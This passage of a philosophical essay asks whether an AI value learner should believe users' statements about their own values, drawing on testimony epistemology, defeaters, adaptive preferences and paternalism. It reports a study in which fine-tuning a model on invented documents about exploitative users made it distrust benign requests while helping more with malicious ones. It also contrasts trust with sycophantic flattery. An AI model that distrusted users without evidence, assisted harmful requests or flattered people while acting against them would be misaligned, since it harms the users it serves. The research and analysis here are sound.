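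Influence can run the other way too. If she works out what she values by looking back at how she has spent her evenings, her statement is partly a summary of those evenings. Her husband may be passing on what she said at dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him and says so herself, but he is wrong. A listener who treated Kate and the therapist as separate sources would count her supposed authority on the matter as support for his opinion, even though she got that opinion from him.

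The program could give more weight to evenings before it asked its question, although Ana may have been telling her friends the same thing for years. It could also look for occasions when acting on what she said meant giving something up and nobody would have known if she hadn't done so.

### Choosing between coherent accounts of Ana

Coherence is an imperfect guide to truth, even when reports come from independent sources that each have some credibility. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even when other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann constructed two sets of three claims, one of which is more probable if the sources' reliability is low and the other if it is high. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other set is more probable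 at some level of reliability.

Huemer disputes the proofs' assumptions, including that coherence depends only on the reports' content. If Ana says twice that her family comes first, the content is the same as if she and her sister each say it once, but only the second case provides real support. Simulations by Staffan Angere suggest that, for nearly all the measures in use, higher coherence usually goes with higher probability. A program can therefore reasonably prefer a coherent account of Ana, and treat a clash between what she says and how she spends her evenings as a reason to look again, as long as it doesn't treat coherence as proof.

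An older objection to coherentism, that two incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent, is especially serious here. Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image of Ana can be extended so that she also regrets getting what she wanted and says the opposite of what is true. This account is then as coherent as the ordinary one and predicts her words and actions equally well. Anyone would rightly choose the ordinary account, but they would be relying on a prior belief that people's words and actions tend to indicate what they value.

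Some source must therefore have credibility before the checking begins. Lewis's requirement applies to witnesses of any kind, so it doesn't establish that this source should be Ana's word. A listener could start by assuming that people mostly do what they value, and come to trust reports that match people's conduct. She could instead start by trusting reports and use them to find out how often people act on their values. She could also give both a little credibility and use each to correct the other.

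On the day Ana installs the program, she says her family matters more to her than her career, but her late hours suggest the opposite. If the program treats these as independent evidence and gives each a Bayes factor of 1.5 in its own direction, they cancel out and its belief stays at 0.50. To decide about the seven o'clock meeting, it needs a reason to give one more weight than the other, and having to trust something is not such a reason.

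## Is a machine entitled to trust in the way a person is?

If listeners have a right to believe what people tell them, that is one reason to give Ana's word more weight than her late hours. Philosophers have defended this right on several grounds, always with human listeners in mind, so a calendar program has it only if those grounds also apply to programs.

Most philosophical work on AI and testimony is about machines that speak. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that theories of testimony usually exclude machines as speakers for three reasons: a machine has no intentions, nobody can assess it as a responsible agent, and people can rely on it but cannot, strictly speaking, trust it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that to assert something is to stand behind it, so a machine that nobody can hold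 responsible cannot assert anything. In the case of Ana and her calendar, a person speaks and the machine listens. The philosophers who wrote about a listener's right to believe were not considering this case, so applying their arguments to it is extrapolation, and they might reject the results.

### Nature, reason and convention

Reid based the right to believe others on two natural dispositions that fit together, one to speak the truth and one to believe what others say. Ana still has the first when she types to a program, though she may take less care than she would with a friend. The program has the second only if engineers gave it that disposition, and they could just as easily have made it doubt her. This difference may not matter much, because a listener's trust turns out well when speakers are mostly truthful, and that depends on the speakers. But Reid's followers also credit people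 with some sense of when not to trust a speaker, and engineers would have to build that in too.

Burge argues that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source. His argument requires only a listener that understands what it hears, so if the program understands Ana, the argument does not exclude it for not being human. The inference from intelligible speech to a rational source is less secure now than when Burge published the argument in 1993, when nearly every intelligible sentence came from a person. A calendar program today also reads messages that other programs wrote, and a sentence such as "my family comes first" may come from something that has no family. Human readers have the same problem, but it hardly arises for an answer that Ana types herself.

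Graham bases entitlement on function. Graham's *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* holds, as a first approximation, that a belief has warrant if it comes from a normally functioning process that has forming true beliefs as a function and is reliable in normal conditions. *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension* applies this approach to comprehension, the capacity that takes a listener from hearing words to believing what a speaker says. On a common account of functions, the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping is the reason animals still have hearts. Similarly, if people have kept their capacity to believe what they hear because it gave them true beliefs often enough, then giving them true beliefs is its function. A listener with such a capacity would be entitled to use it without evidence that speakers are reliable.

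Training also preserves some dispositions and removes others, so on this account a trained program could have functions too, and these would depend on what the training rewarded. Suppose engineers reward one program when its plans turn out well for people, and another when people rate its replies highly. Both may learn to accept what users say about themselves, the first because doing so leads to better plans and the second because people like to be believed. The two might treat Ana's report identically, but only the first would have anything like Graham's entitlement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is often closer to how the second is trained.

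The philosopher David Lewis argued in "Languages and Language" (1975) that people who share a language share a convention of truthfulness and trust. Being truthful in English means trying not to utter false English sentences. Being trusting means expecting others to be truthful, and so tending to believe what they say. This counts as a convention because people who want to communicate have reason to keep to it as long as others do, although they could all have settled on a different language.

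A program that did not trust people could damage this convention. Suppose it assumes that users exaggerate and discounts everything they say about their priorities. Ana writes "I'd rather not work evenings", sees no effect, and changes it to "I can never work evenings". The new sentence is false, and the program's assumption now looks justified. If enough listeners behaved like this, people would stop meaning what they say when they describe their priorities. That is a good reason for a program that deals with people in their own language to trust them by default. But the convention only requires speakers to try to be truthful, and Ana can try and still be wrong about her own priorities.

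### Giving someone one's word

According to the assurance view, whose main defenders include Moran and Hinchman, a listener's justification comes at least partly from the speaker's assurance that something is true, and this assurance is not a kind of evidence. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* bases its version of the view on the difference between telling someone something and merely asserting it in his presence. A woman tells a man that it is noon if she says so intending him to gain access to a reason to believe it by recognising this intention, and he does recognise it. Understanding what she is doing makes the reason available to him, and he acquires it by trusting her.

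Hinchman supports this analysis by considering how people react when a listener does not trust them. If the woman tells the man that it is noon and he treats her saying so as no reason at all to believe it, he slights her. He would not slight her if he had only overheard her say it to someone else, or if he doubted her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post. People can also assert something while declining to give their word for it. A speaker may say that a paradox is older than people think, then add "don't take my word for it" and name a book. A man who thinks his partner was cruel to her mother may muse aloud about it instead of telling her, because telling her would entitle her to make him justify it.

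On Hinchman's account, trusting a speaker's assurance provides no justification for belief if the speaker is untrustworthy on the subject, or if there is good evidence of this that the listener ought to have. The listener need not look for such evidence, but he must be disposed to respond to it. Hinchman thinks reductionists miss the point of trust, because someone who already has evidence that a speaker is reliable does not need to trust her and can treat her as a "truth-gauge" instead.

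In *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Schmitt interprets Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* as holding that a speaker's assurance makes her words a reason for belief, while background conditions determine whether that reason is a good one. These conditions include the speaker's sincerity and whether she took proper care in forming her belief. If this is right, Ana's sincere word that her family comes first could be a reason to believe it, but a bad one, because she had never thought about it carefully.

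Moran compares giving an assurance to making a promise, and Schmitt objects that the two work differently. A promise has to be accepted, so if someone offers to weed a neighbour's garden and the neighbour just shrugs, there is no promise, whereas an assurance needs only a listener who understands it. A lukewarm promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one, but a lukewarm assurance gives a weaker reason for belief. Schmitt's main objection is that an assurance may give the listener a practical reason to go along with the speaker but no reason to think that what she says is true.

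Jennifer Lackey's eavesdropper case illustrates a similar difficulty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open while Evelyn secretly listens. You and Evelyn are equally good at judging testimony, have the same background information about your friend, and have no reason to doubt her. Your friend gave her assurance only to you, yet it is hard to see how your belief could be better justified than Evelyn's. If it isn't, the assurance has added nothing to your belief's justification.

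A defender can answer that you are entitled to ask your friend to back up what she said, and to complain if she lied to you, while Evelyn is not. That is a real difference in what you and your friend owe each other, but it does not make your belief more likely to be true. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, asks why an assurance should be a reason for belief at all, when speakers lie and also vouch for things they have no authority to vouch for. He argues that the reason appears once we recognise that people trust what others tell them, and that trust supports beliefs based on evidence in the same way. On this account, trust provides much of the reason for belief that the assurance was supposed to provide.

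Critics also say that the view requires too much of listeners. To recognise an assurance, a listener must think about what the speaker intends him to think about her intentions. According to research described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children cannot do this until about age five or six. But three-year-olds learn from what their parents tell them, so people must be able to gain justified beliefs from testimony without recognising it as an assurance. If so, a program might not need to recognise assurances either.

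### Typing to a machine

On Hinchman's analysis, Ana can give her program an assurance only if she intends it to recognise that she is offering her word, and it does recognise this. If she just drags "family" above "career" on a settings screen, she has no such intention and is adjusting a device, as she would a thermostat. If she types "Please believe me, my family comes first", she is at least writing as though someone were there to believe her. A language model can describe a user's aims fluently, but it is an open question whether this amounts to recognising an intention. If it doesn't, her attempt to tell the program something fails, as it would if she spoke to someone who couldn't hear her.

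The example of the watch doesn't fully apply to reports of values. The man could doubt the watch without doubting the woman who wore it, but Ana uses no separate instrument to report her own priorities, so anyone who doubts the report doubts her. A friend who said "I'm sure you mean it, but I don't think you know yourself" would probably offend her, even though he accepted her sincerity. It is less clear that a program can slight her. She might only be irritated, as she would be by a ticket machine that kept rejecting her coin, or she might think that the company behind the program had judged her.

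A program can also process everything Ana says without believing *her*, in the assurance theorists' sense. Nickel gives the example of Frost, who says that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. Someone who believes Frost does not treat his claim as one more piece of evidence to weigh. A value learner that uses the Boltzmann formula does treat people's words that way, so it could assign a probability of 0.99 to what Ana said and still be using her as a truth-gauge.

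The eavesdropper case suggests that this may matter very little for the program. The program is in roughly Evelyn's position, since it has Ana's words but perhaps not her assurance. If Lackey is right, Evelyn's belief is as well justified as anyone's, and the program loses nothing. If Lackey is wrong, people have a source of justification that the program may lack. Either way, the program can use evidence about how reliable people are. But unless it can receive an assurance, it can't use the assurance view to justify starting with a distribution that favors trust, such as Beta(9, 1).

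Schmitt's practical reason could still apply. If Ana knows that the program will act on her answer, she accepts some responsibility for the result, and the evenings at stake are mostly her own. This is a fair reason to go along with her when the program arranges her calendar, but a much weaker one when her answer also determines who has to take the client's call in her place.

### The aliens' notebook

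In another of Lackey's examples, you see a group of aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be in English, and it seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no evidence that this is false, but it would be irrational to believe it, because you have no idea whether these aliens record facts, make up stories or tell jokes, or whether their marks mean what the same marks mean in English. Critics of anti-reductionism conclude that a listener needs positive reasons to believe what they are told.

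An anti-reductionist could say that the strangeness of the situation is a defeater. But a listener can recognise the situation as strange only by comparing it with ordinary conversations, which she already knows a great deal about. Even the traveller looking for her hotel knew how people usually respond when asked for directions.

A machine that knew nothing about people would be like the reader of the notebook, with human beings as the aliens. It might have no reason to doubt Ana when she says her family comes first, but it would not know whether creatures like her usually mean what they say about their values, or whether they know what they value most. If Lackey's example works, such a machine would not be justified in believing her.

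Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including confessions, lies, apologies, divorce memoirs and advice columns, so they are not in that position. In one respect, a model has more to draw on than the traveller did, because this writing contains plenty of information about what people mean when they say that family comes first, and shows that some people who say it spend little time with their families.

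Reductionists, however, require reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony, and a model trained only on text has little besides testimony. It is in the predicament Coady described, able to check speakers only against other speakers. Some AI systems can escape it as the traveller did when she found her hotel, by acting on what people tell them. If a user says that her software crashes when it starts, an AI agent can run it. But the agent cannot run anything to find out whether Ana values her family above her career. Anti-reductionists will be less troubled by this, since people also learn much of what they know about one another from what others say. They should still worry if the training text gives a false picture of people.

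### What models read about their users

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested whether descriptions of users change how a model treats people. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, each on one of four sets of invented documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. All four sets described people using AI in the same 1,625 situations, drawn from public reports. The sets differed only in people's usual motive for using AI, which was to help others in the first set, to exploit others in the second, to pursue legitimate goals of their own in the third, and just to finish the task in the fourth. For example, a researcher reviewing the literature made findings accessible to peers and practitioners in the first set and misled funders in the second. Each set contained 12,358 training documents, and the researchers repeated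 the training three times per set.

Kumar and colleagues call the copies that read about helpful users "prosocial" and those that read about exploitative users "antisocial". They then had the models play a trust game. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. That amount triples, and the other player may return some of the money. Before deciding, the model may see a record of how that player treated earlier partners.

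| Who decides how much to return | Record of ten exchanges | Prosocial models send | Antisocial models send |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Generous | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
| A user of AI assistants | Generous | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| A random device | Generous | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| A person | Exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| A random device | Exploitative | $5.40 | $7.20 |

The antisocial models sent most of their money to a device whose record was as bad as the person's, so their behavior was not just greater caution with money. Users of AI assistants, the group in the documents, received about half as much as other people with identical generous records. When there was no record, the antisocial models also sent less to people and to AI users than the prosocial models did, and predicted smaller returns.

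Some results were harder to explain. Both kinds of model sent more to strangers than the original model did. Both sent nothing after seeing three exploitative exchanges, yet the prosocial models sent $4.30 after seeing ten. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the work with another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the prosocial copies again sent more to a stranger ($3.40 against $1.10), but they did not expect more back.

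Another experiment, closer to Ana's situation, tested what the models assumed about people who asked for help. Each request came in a benign version, a malicious one, and a "dual-use" one that could serve either purpose. The antisocial models attributed bad intent to 78 per cent of the benign requests, and no other model did so for more than 2 per cent. The researchers also showed the models five earlier requests from the same user. For dual-use requests, the other trained models were 26 to 29 percentage points more likely to attribute bad intent after an exploitative history than after a helpful one. The user's history made no difference to the antisocial models' judgments, which were about as unresponsive to evidence as the infatuated Quinn's but erred toward distrust.

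Despite their suspicion, the antisocial models gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did, scoring 0.27 against 0.03 on the researchers' scale of assistance. They gave less help with benign requests, scoring 0.79 against 0.87. When antisocial documents made up just 1 per cent of the training text, models endorsed the antisocial description of users 64 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent after training on web text alone.

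Real reports about AI users are more varied than these documents, which presented one motive as an established fact or took it for granted. The experiments also concern people's intentions, not their self-knowledge, so they bear more on whether a model would think Ana sincere than whether it would think her competent. Still, they weaken the claim that a model's training gives it good background knowledge of people. The prosocial and antisocial copies both had a detailed picture of their users, and at most one of those pictures could be accurate. Kumar and colleagues add that a favourable picture may be poorly calibrated, since the prosocial models kept sending money to players with long records of exploitation.

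### The people who design the listener

Perhaps Ana's program needs no justification of its own for accepting her word. Freiman notes that philosophers usually explain trust in a technology as trust in the people behind it. On this view, trusting a bridge means trusting the people who built and maintain it. Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's outputs can justify beliefs only where people accept responsibility for them. By extension, the program's designers would need to be justified in making it accept Ana's word.

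Designers could meet the reductionist's demand more easily than the program could. They have lived among people and can read research such as Ellis and Huang's, which found that people's written instructions predicted their choices nearly as well as their past choices did. They can use such evidence to decide how much a new program should trust its users.

But designers never hear Ana. They can justify a policy for everyone who will use the program, whereas local reductionists want reasons to believe a particular speaker on a particular occasion. The traveller had no time to investigate the man in the street, and a three-year-old cannot investigate her parents. A company with a research staff and a million users can find out a good deal about when people's reports mislead, so it has a weaker claim than the traveller to trust people without evidence, at least when it is choosing a policy.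 During a single conversation with Ana, its program may be no better able to investigate than the traveller was.

AI companies publish policies on believing users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them, because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing to it. By default, Claude should treat a user as a relatively but not unconditionally trusted adult member of the public. It should be more sceptical of claims that would unlock riskier behaviour than of requests for more caution. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to assume good intentions by default, within fixed limits.

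These rules are mainly about misuse, as when someone claims to be a nurse and asks about dangerous doses of a drug. By the same reasoning, a model should readily accept what Ana says, since nobody obtains dangerous help by claiming to put family first. But imagining everyone who might send a message has a drawback for her. If 800 out of 1,000 people who say that family comes first are right about themselves, the best single policy may be to believe them all, even though it would serve the other 200 badly. Ana could be one of those 200, and a program that used only information about the group could not determine whether she was.

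### Believing people and pleasing them

A program that believes what people say about their values may look sycophantic, as though it were agreeing with them in order to please them. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to change their position just to agree with a user. When Ana says that her family comes first, a trusting program and a sycophantic one may give the same reply, but in other cases their replies differ.

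| Situation | A program that trusts Ana | A program that aims to please her |
|---|---|---|
| She says, "My career comes first, and I'm not proud of it" | Believes her | Assures her that she obviously puts her family first |
| She says, "Family comes first, so my manager is wrong about the deadline" | Believes her about her values and checks the deadline | Agrees about both |
| It finds her email saying that she talks about family only to please her mother | Has a reason to doubt her earlier statement | Keeps agreeing for as long as she repeats it |

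A sycophantic program might believe nothing Ana says about herself. It could praise her devotion to her family and then accept the seven o'clock meeting for her. Its handling of her calendar while she is on a plane is therefore a better test of its trust than what it says to her.

Kumar and colleagues also measured sycophancy, using 300 requests for advice. They first had each model state its assumptions about the user, because earlier research had found that such assumptions drive sycophancy, most commonly the assumption that the user wants validation. The antisocial models were more likely than the others to assume that users wanted validation rather than an objective answer. Yet their replies were the least sycophantic on all three measures, which included how much a reply validated the user and how much it accepted the user's framing of the problem.

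The models' descriptions of users suggest one possible explanation. In one request, a user who felt they had already done a lot for their husband asked whether it would be wrong not to help him negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described a person who felt unappreciated and wanted emotional balance. An antisocial model described someone using the repair "as a tool for emotional leverage". Manipulation, deception, coercion or gaining an advantage over others appeared in 36 per cent of the antisocial models' descriptions, and in at most 8 per cent of the other models'. A model that describes people as ill-intentioned may be unlikely to flatter them. A developer who chose among these models by their sycophancy scores alone would have picked the one that attributed bad intent to users in 78 per cent of harmless requests.

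## When may a listener set aside what someone says they value?

The antisocial models in Kumar and colleagues' experiment treated people as suspect without any negative information about them. A listener who trusts by default needs a defeater before doubting someone. The American philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into rebutting and undercutting ones. In Graham and Lyons's simplified definitions, from *The Structure of Defeat*, a rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a belief is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to think that one's grounds for the belief are inadequate. If Carol sees what looks like an apple, picks it up and feels polished stone, she has a rebutting defeater. If she sees an object that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it, she has an undercutting defeater. The object's appearance no longer shows that it is red, though the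 light gives her no reason to think it is green.

The email in which Ana says that she talks about family only to please her mother is an undercutting defeater, because it explains why she would say that her family comes first whether or not that is true. If the program found a letter in which Ana told an old friend that work has always mattered more to her than anything at home, the letter would be a rebutting defeater. The letter is also Ana's testimony, so a program that accepted it would be choosing one of her statements over another.

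Suppose Ana's statement has raised the program's probability that family comes first from 0.50 to 0.90. An undercutting defeater, such as the email, lowers the statement's Bayes factor towards 1, so it can return the probability to 0.50 but normally no lower. A rebutting defeater, such as the letter, has its own Bayes factor and can push the probability below 0.50. If the letter is 27 times more probable if her career comes first than if her family does, the odds fall from 9 to 1 in favour of family to 3 to 1 against, a probability of 0.25. The program should respond to the email by asking Ana again, preferably where her mother won't hear, and to the letter by asking her about the contradiction.

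Defeaters can mislead, as the email would if Ana had written it as a joke. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes a witness who sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he was abroad and that his identical twin was in the library, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. McGrath notes in *Undercutting Defeat* that the original ground for a belief remains even when a defeater stops it from justifying the belief. The program should keep Ana's statement on file because it may later justify belief again.

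Lackey holds that even an unjustified doubt can defeat a belief. Graham and Lyons disagree, and imagine someone who has strong evidence for a belief and then, because of wishful thinking or a brain tumour, forms another belief that conflicts with it. It is implausible that she should give up the first belief. If Lackey were right, a listener who was prejudiced against working mothers would lose her justification for believing Ana just by holding the prejudice firmly enough. Graham and Lyons's view seems better here because it requires a doubt to have some support before it can count against what a person says.

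### Strategic answers and self-deception

Suppose Ana's firm divides evening shifts among five colleagues using a program that spares anyone who puts family first. All five have a reason to say that they do. If two of them really do and all five say so, the program should assign each person a 0.40 probability of putting family first, the same as before anyone spoke. This motive undercuts Ana's report but doesn't rebut it, since she may be one of the two. The firm could get better answers by giving each person ten points to divide among the evenings they want to keep free, so that Ana would have to give up one evening to protect another.

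Self-deception is harder to detect because a self-deceived person is sincere. Roughly, she believes something against the evidence because she wants it to be true. The comfort of a belief isn't by itself a reason to set aside her report, since true beliefs can be comforting too. A better sign would be that Ana judges other people by a different standard. The program could describe a man with her timetable and her family, and ask what he seems to care about most. If she says he obviously cares only about work, and can't name any relevant difference between them, she has undercut her own report.

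A listener who suspects someone of self-deception can't count both an admission and a denial as evidence for it, though accusers often treat a denial as further proof. Under probability theory, the listener's probability before asking must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. If an admission would raise the probability of self-deception, a denial must lower it, perhaps only slightly.

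### Preferences formed under deprivation

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they do not notice. He distinguished these from preferences people form by deliberately training themselves to be content, or by trying both options and learning which they like. Suppose Ana's firm has never promoted a mother, and after ten years there she says she doesn't want promotion. If the firm changed its policy and she soon became eager to apply, this would suggest that her earlier preference had been adaptive.

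The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applies the idea to severe deprivation in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men there could move up to better-paid work but women could not, and Jayamma seemed to accept this. Nussbaum argues that such acceptance cannot settle whether people are doing well or being treated justly. She judges their situation by a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings. Relying only on satisfaction would reward an employer for lowering people's expectations, though one may worry about who gets to write such a list.

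Adaptation is usually no reason to doubt the report itself. Ana may be right that she doesn't want promotion now. A value learner draws two conclusions from her statement, one about what she values and one about what would serve her. Deprivation mainly weakens the conclusion about what would serve her. It weakens the conclusion about what she values only if the learner takes her to mean that she would turn down promotion even if the firm offered it to mothers.

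Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines a preference as adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and if she would probably change it after scrutinising it in better conditions. Khader warns outsiders not to conclude that deprived people cannot judge their own lives. A woman who gives her husband most of the food may think that she needs less than he does, or she may know exactly what she is giving up and do it to keep a home for her children. For Khader, suspecting that a preference is adaptive is a reason to talk to the person who has it. The calendar program could tell Ana that two mothers were promoted this year and ask whether this changes anything, but it should not apply for promotion on her behalf.

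### Answers the listener has shaped

A single question can lead Ana to form a ranking, and a program that talks to her every day has many more chances to influence her. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) reports that users of AI companions described a gradual change in how they saw themselves. One had become more confident, but couldn't say whether this came from working through psychological problems or from "the raw affirmation that AI is so prone to give". Another used the companion to put half-formed views into words, and gained a stronger sense of identity. Neither account shows whether the companion helped its user discover something or helped create it.

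People sometimes resist an AI's attempts to reframe their thoughts. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI system restated people's thoughts in more positive terms, in the first person, as if it were them. One participant objected that it knew nothing about them beyond what they had written. Another compared it to a stranger whose opinion didn't matter.

If the program spends a month telling Ana how devoted she is to her son, her next statement about her values is weaker evidence of what she valued before that month. Her satisfaction with the evenings it plans would also be weak evidence that the program had served her well, because it had helped form the values she was using to judge it. The worry would be greater if her employer had designed the program and it had spent the month praising her dedication to work.

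### Does a mismatch with behaviour count?

Ana's late hours are the most obvious reason to doubt her. Someone who treats them as a defeater can argue that values are supposed to guide conduct, so a value that never affected what she did would hardly be a value. Leaving work early also requires Ana to give something up, while saying that family comes first does not.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) describes a historian who scored herself five out of six on caring for nature. An AI model that had read her conversations with a chatbot scored her two. She thought the distinction was fair, and said that she cared for nature a lot but wasn't doing much to help. She admitted that her conduct fell short but still claimed the value, and it isn't obvious that she was wrong.

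On the other side, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may not be able to put all their values on a single scale. Ana's staying late could show which reason she acted on that evening without showing any general ranking of her values. They add that people systematically depart from ideal choice, for instance by responding to how someone describes the options. If her firm describes overtime pay as money she will lose by leaving, Ana may stay on evenings when she would otherwise have gone home.

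A mismatch therefore becomes a defeater only when the listener adds a justified claim about how Ana's values would show in her behaviour, and the defeater's strength depends on that claim. Suppose she would stay late on 80 per cent of evenings if her career came first, and on 60 per cent if her family did, because overtime pays for her son's care. One late evening then has a Bayes factor of 0.75 for her statement. If the program treated twenty late evenings as independent, the statement's probability would drop from 0.90 to about 0.03. But if a single arrangement, such as her contract, settled all twenty, they would count as one piece of evidence, and the probability would drop only to 0.87.

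Now suppose her son's care becomes free, her manager stops threatening her, and her colleagues start going home at five. If she fills her evenings with new projects for a year and never regrets it, most of the innocent explanations no longer apply. The mismatch is then a strong rebutting defeater. A listener should still tell her about it, because she may know of an explanation nobody else has considered.

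### What a listener owes the speaker

Some reasons for trusting people are moral. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, who wrote *Against Gullibility*) describes testimonial injustice, which occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In one of her examples, from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge rightly suspects Ripley of killing Dickie, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Fricker argues that such treatment wrongs a person in her capacity as someone who knows things.

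A listener would wrong Ana in this way by assuming that no mother who works late could put her family first. Fricker thinks listeners should notice the effect of their prejudice and correct for it, giving the speaker the credibility she would otherwise have received. This is a reason to believe Ana as far as the evidence supports her, but no further. Not every wrong judgement about her is an injustice, because a listener can make an honest mistake.

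A different objection is that a listener disrespects Ana by treating what she says as a symptom. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished ordinary involvement with another person from an objective attitude, in which we see her as someone to manage, treat or cure. A program that heard "family comes first" and looked only for what had caused Ana to say it would be taking something like this attitude. But a listener can doubt Ana without taking it. When her husband says "You say that, but you're never home", he invites her to answer. Respect therefore gives a listener a strong reason to tell Ana about the evidence against her claim and listen to her reply, though the reply may still be false.

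John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives two reasons against paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. Mill thought an ordinary person knows far more about his own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, which is a reason to believe what he says about them. He also thought a person's way of living is best for him partly because it is his own. This supports letting him live that way even if others doubt his judgement. Mill allowed an official to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If he knows the danger and still wants to cross, others should generally let him.

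Some philosophers think that moral reasons can bear on belief as well as action. In "Doxastic Wronging" (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder imagine a recovering alcoholic, sober for eight months, who comes home from a reception smelling of wine because a guest spilled some on their sleeve. Their spouse concludes that they have been drinking. Basu and Schroeder argue that this belief itself wrongs the person, and that the moral harm of such a belief can raise the amount of evidence needed to justify it. Critics reply that moral harm has no bearing on whether a belief is true, just as a bribe to believe that it is raining has no bearing on the weather.

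Even if Basu and Schroeder are right, their argument supports something weaker than default trust. A higher standard of evidence could require the spouse to suspend judgement, but it wouldn't give the spouse grounds to believe that the person had drunk nothing. Similarly, moral reasons might stop the program from concluding that Ana deceives herself, but they don't make it more likely that her family comes first for her. They support letting her decide how to spend her evenings much better than they support believing her.

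### Letting a patient decide

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires doctors, carers and courts to assume that a person has capacity, the ability to make the decision in question, unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. To overcome the assumption, they must show that, more likely than not, she is unable to make the decision because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. She is unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her choice.

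In 2015 King's College Hospital asked the Court of Protection for permission to give dialysis to a woman known as C. She had damaged her kidneys in an overdose and was refusing the treatment, which might have saved her life. One of her daughters told the court that recovery meant, to her mother, regaining her "sparkle", the glamorous and expensive social life she had lost. The hospital argued that C could not use and weigh the information about her prognosis, but Mr Justice MacDonald found that she could. He acknowledged that many people would consider her decision unreasonable or even immoral, but held that this did not show that she lacked capacity. The hospital had to respect her refusal, and she died soon afterwards.

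The judge had to decide whether C was weighing the information for herself, and her values and the life she had led were evidence of her ability to do so. Her right to refuse did not depend on anyone approving of her values, so he did not have to decide whether they were good. Nor did he have to decide whether she would have changed her mind after a year of treatment.

The assumption of capacity works much like default trust, in that anyone who wants to set it aside has to give a reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers arguably took the language of defeat from law, where fraud or incapacity can void an otherwise complete contract, so the resemblance may not be accidental. But the Act's assumption concerns a person's ability to decide, not the accuracy of what she says about herself. Evidence that most patients misreport their values would therefore not remove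 a particular patient's right to refuse treatment.

When a patient lacks capacity, others must decide in her best interests, and the Act requires them to consider her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Deferring to her is no longer enough, because they need to know what those values are. The calendar program is in a similar position when a client needs an answer while Ana is on a plane, although she can make the decision herself once she lands.

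### Better off in whose judgement?

A program can leave every decision to Ana and still influence what she decides. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that people who design choices should steer choosers towards options that make the choosers better off, "as judged by themselves", while leaving the other options open. A cafeteria might put the fruit before the cake. The calendar program might decline evening meetings automatically and let Ana restore any of them with one tap.

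Ana may judge differently at different times. On Sunday she wants her evenings free, at six on Monday she wants to finish a presentation, and on the train home she wishes she had left. Robert Sugden, an economist and a leading critic of Thaler and Sunstein, doubts that people in such cases always have a hidden preference for a planner to discover. He and two colleagues, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, imagine a man who chooses cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when it is not. Even with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, he might feel more like eating cake when he sees it first. If so, a planner who assumes that he would ignore the display, and says that he "really" wants fruit, is substituting the planner's own judgement for his.

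Sunstein replied that people often have clear aims before anyone nudges them. A driver using satellite navigation already knows where she wants to go, and some people admit they lack self-control and welcome help. He acknowledged that the standard gives less guidance when the nudge shapes what people prefer. Sugden is also wary of treating every wish to eat better as a request for help.

If Ana tells the program that she always regrets staying and wants help leaving, Thaler and Sunstein's standard works well, because she has said which of her judgements should count. If she hasn't, the program has no right to assume that her judgement on Sunday reflects what she really values. It can ask her which judgement should prevail when they conflict.

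### A portrait that five people preferred

Thaler and Sunstein's standard is hardest to apply when a system can change what people think about themselves. Yun, Su and Wang's study shows how this might happen. The historian was one of 20 participants, with an average age of about 23, who exchanged messages for about a month with an AI companion called Day. Day was instructed to chat like a friend and was given no instruction to find out their values. The participants also answered a 57-item survey that measures 19 values, and an AI model later used the conversations to predict each person's answers.

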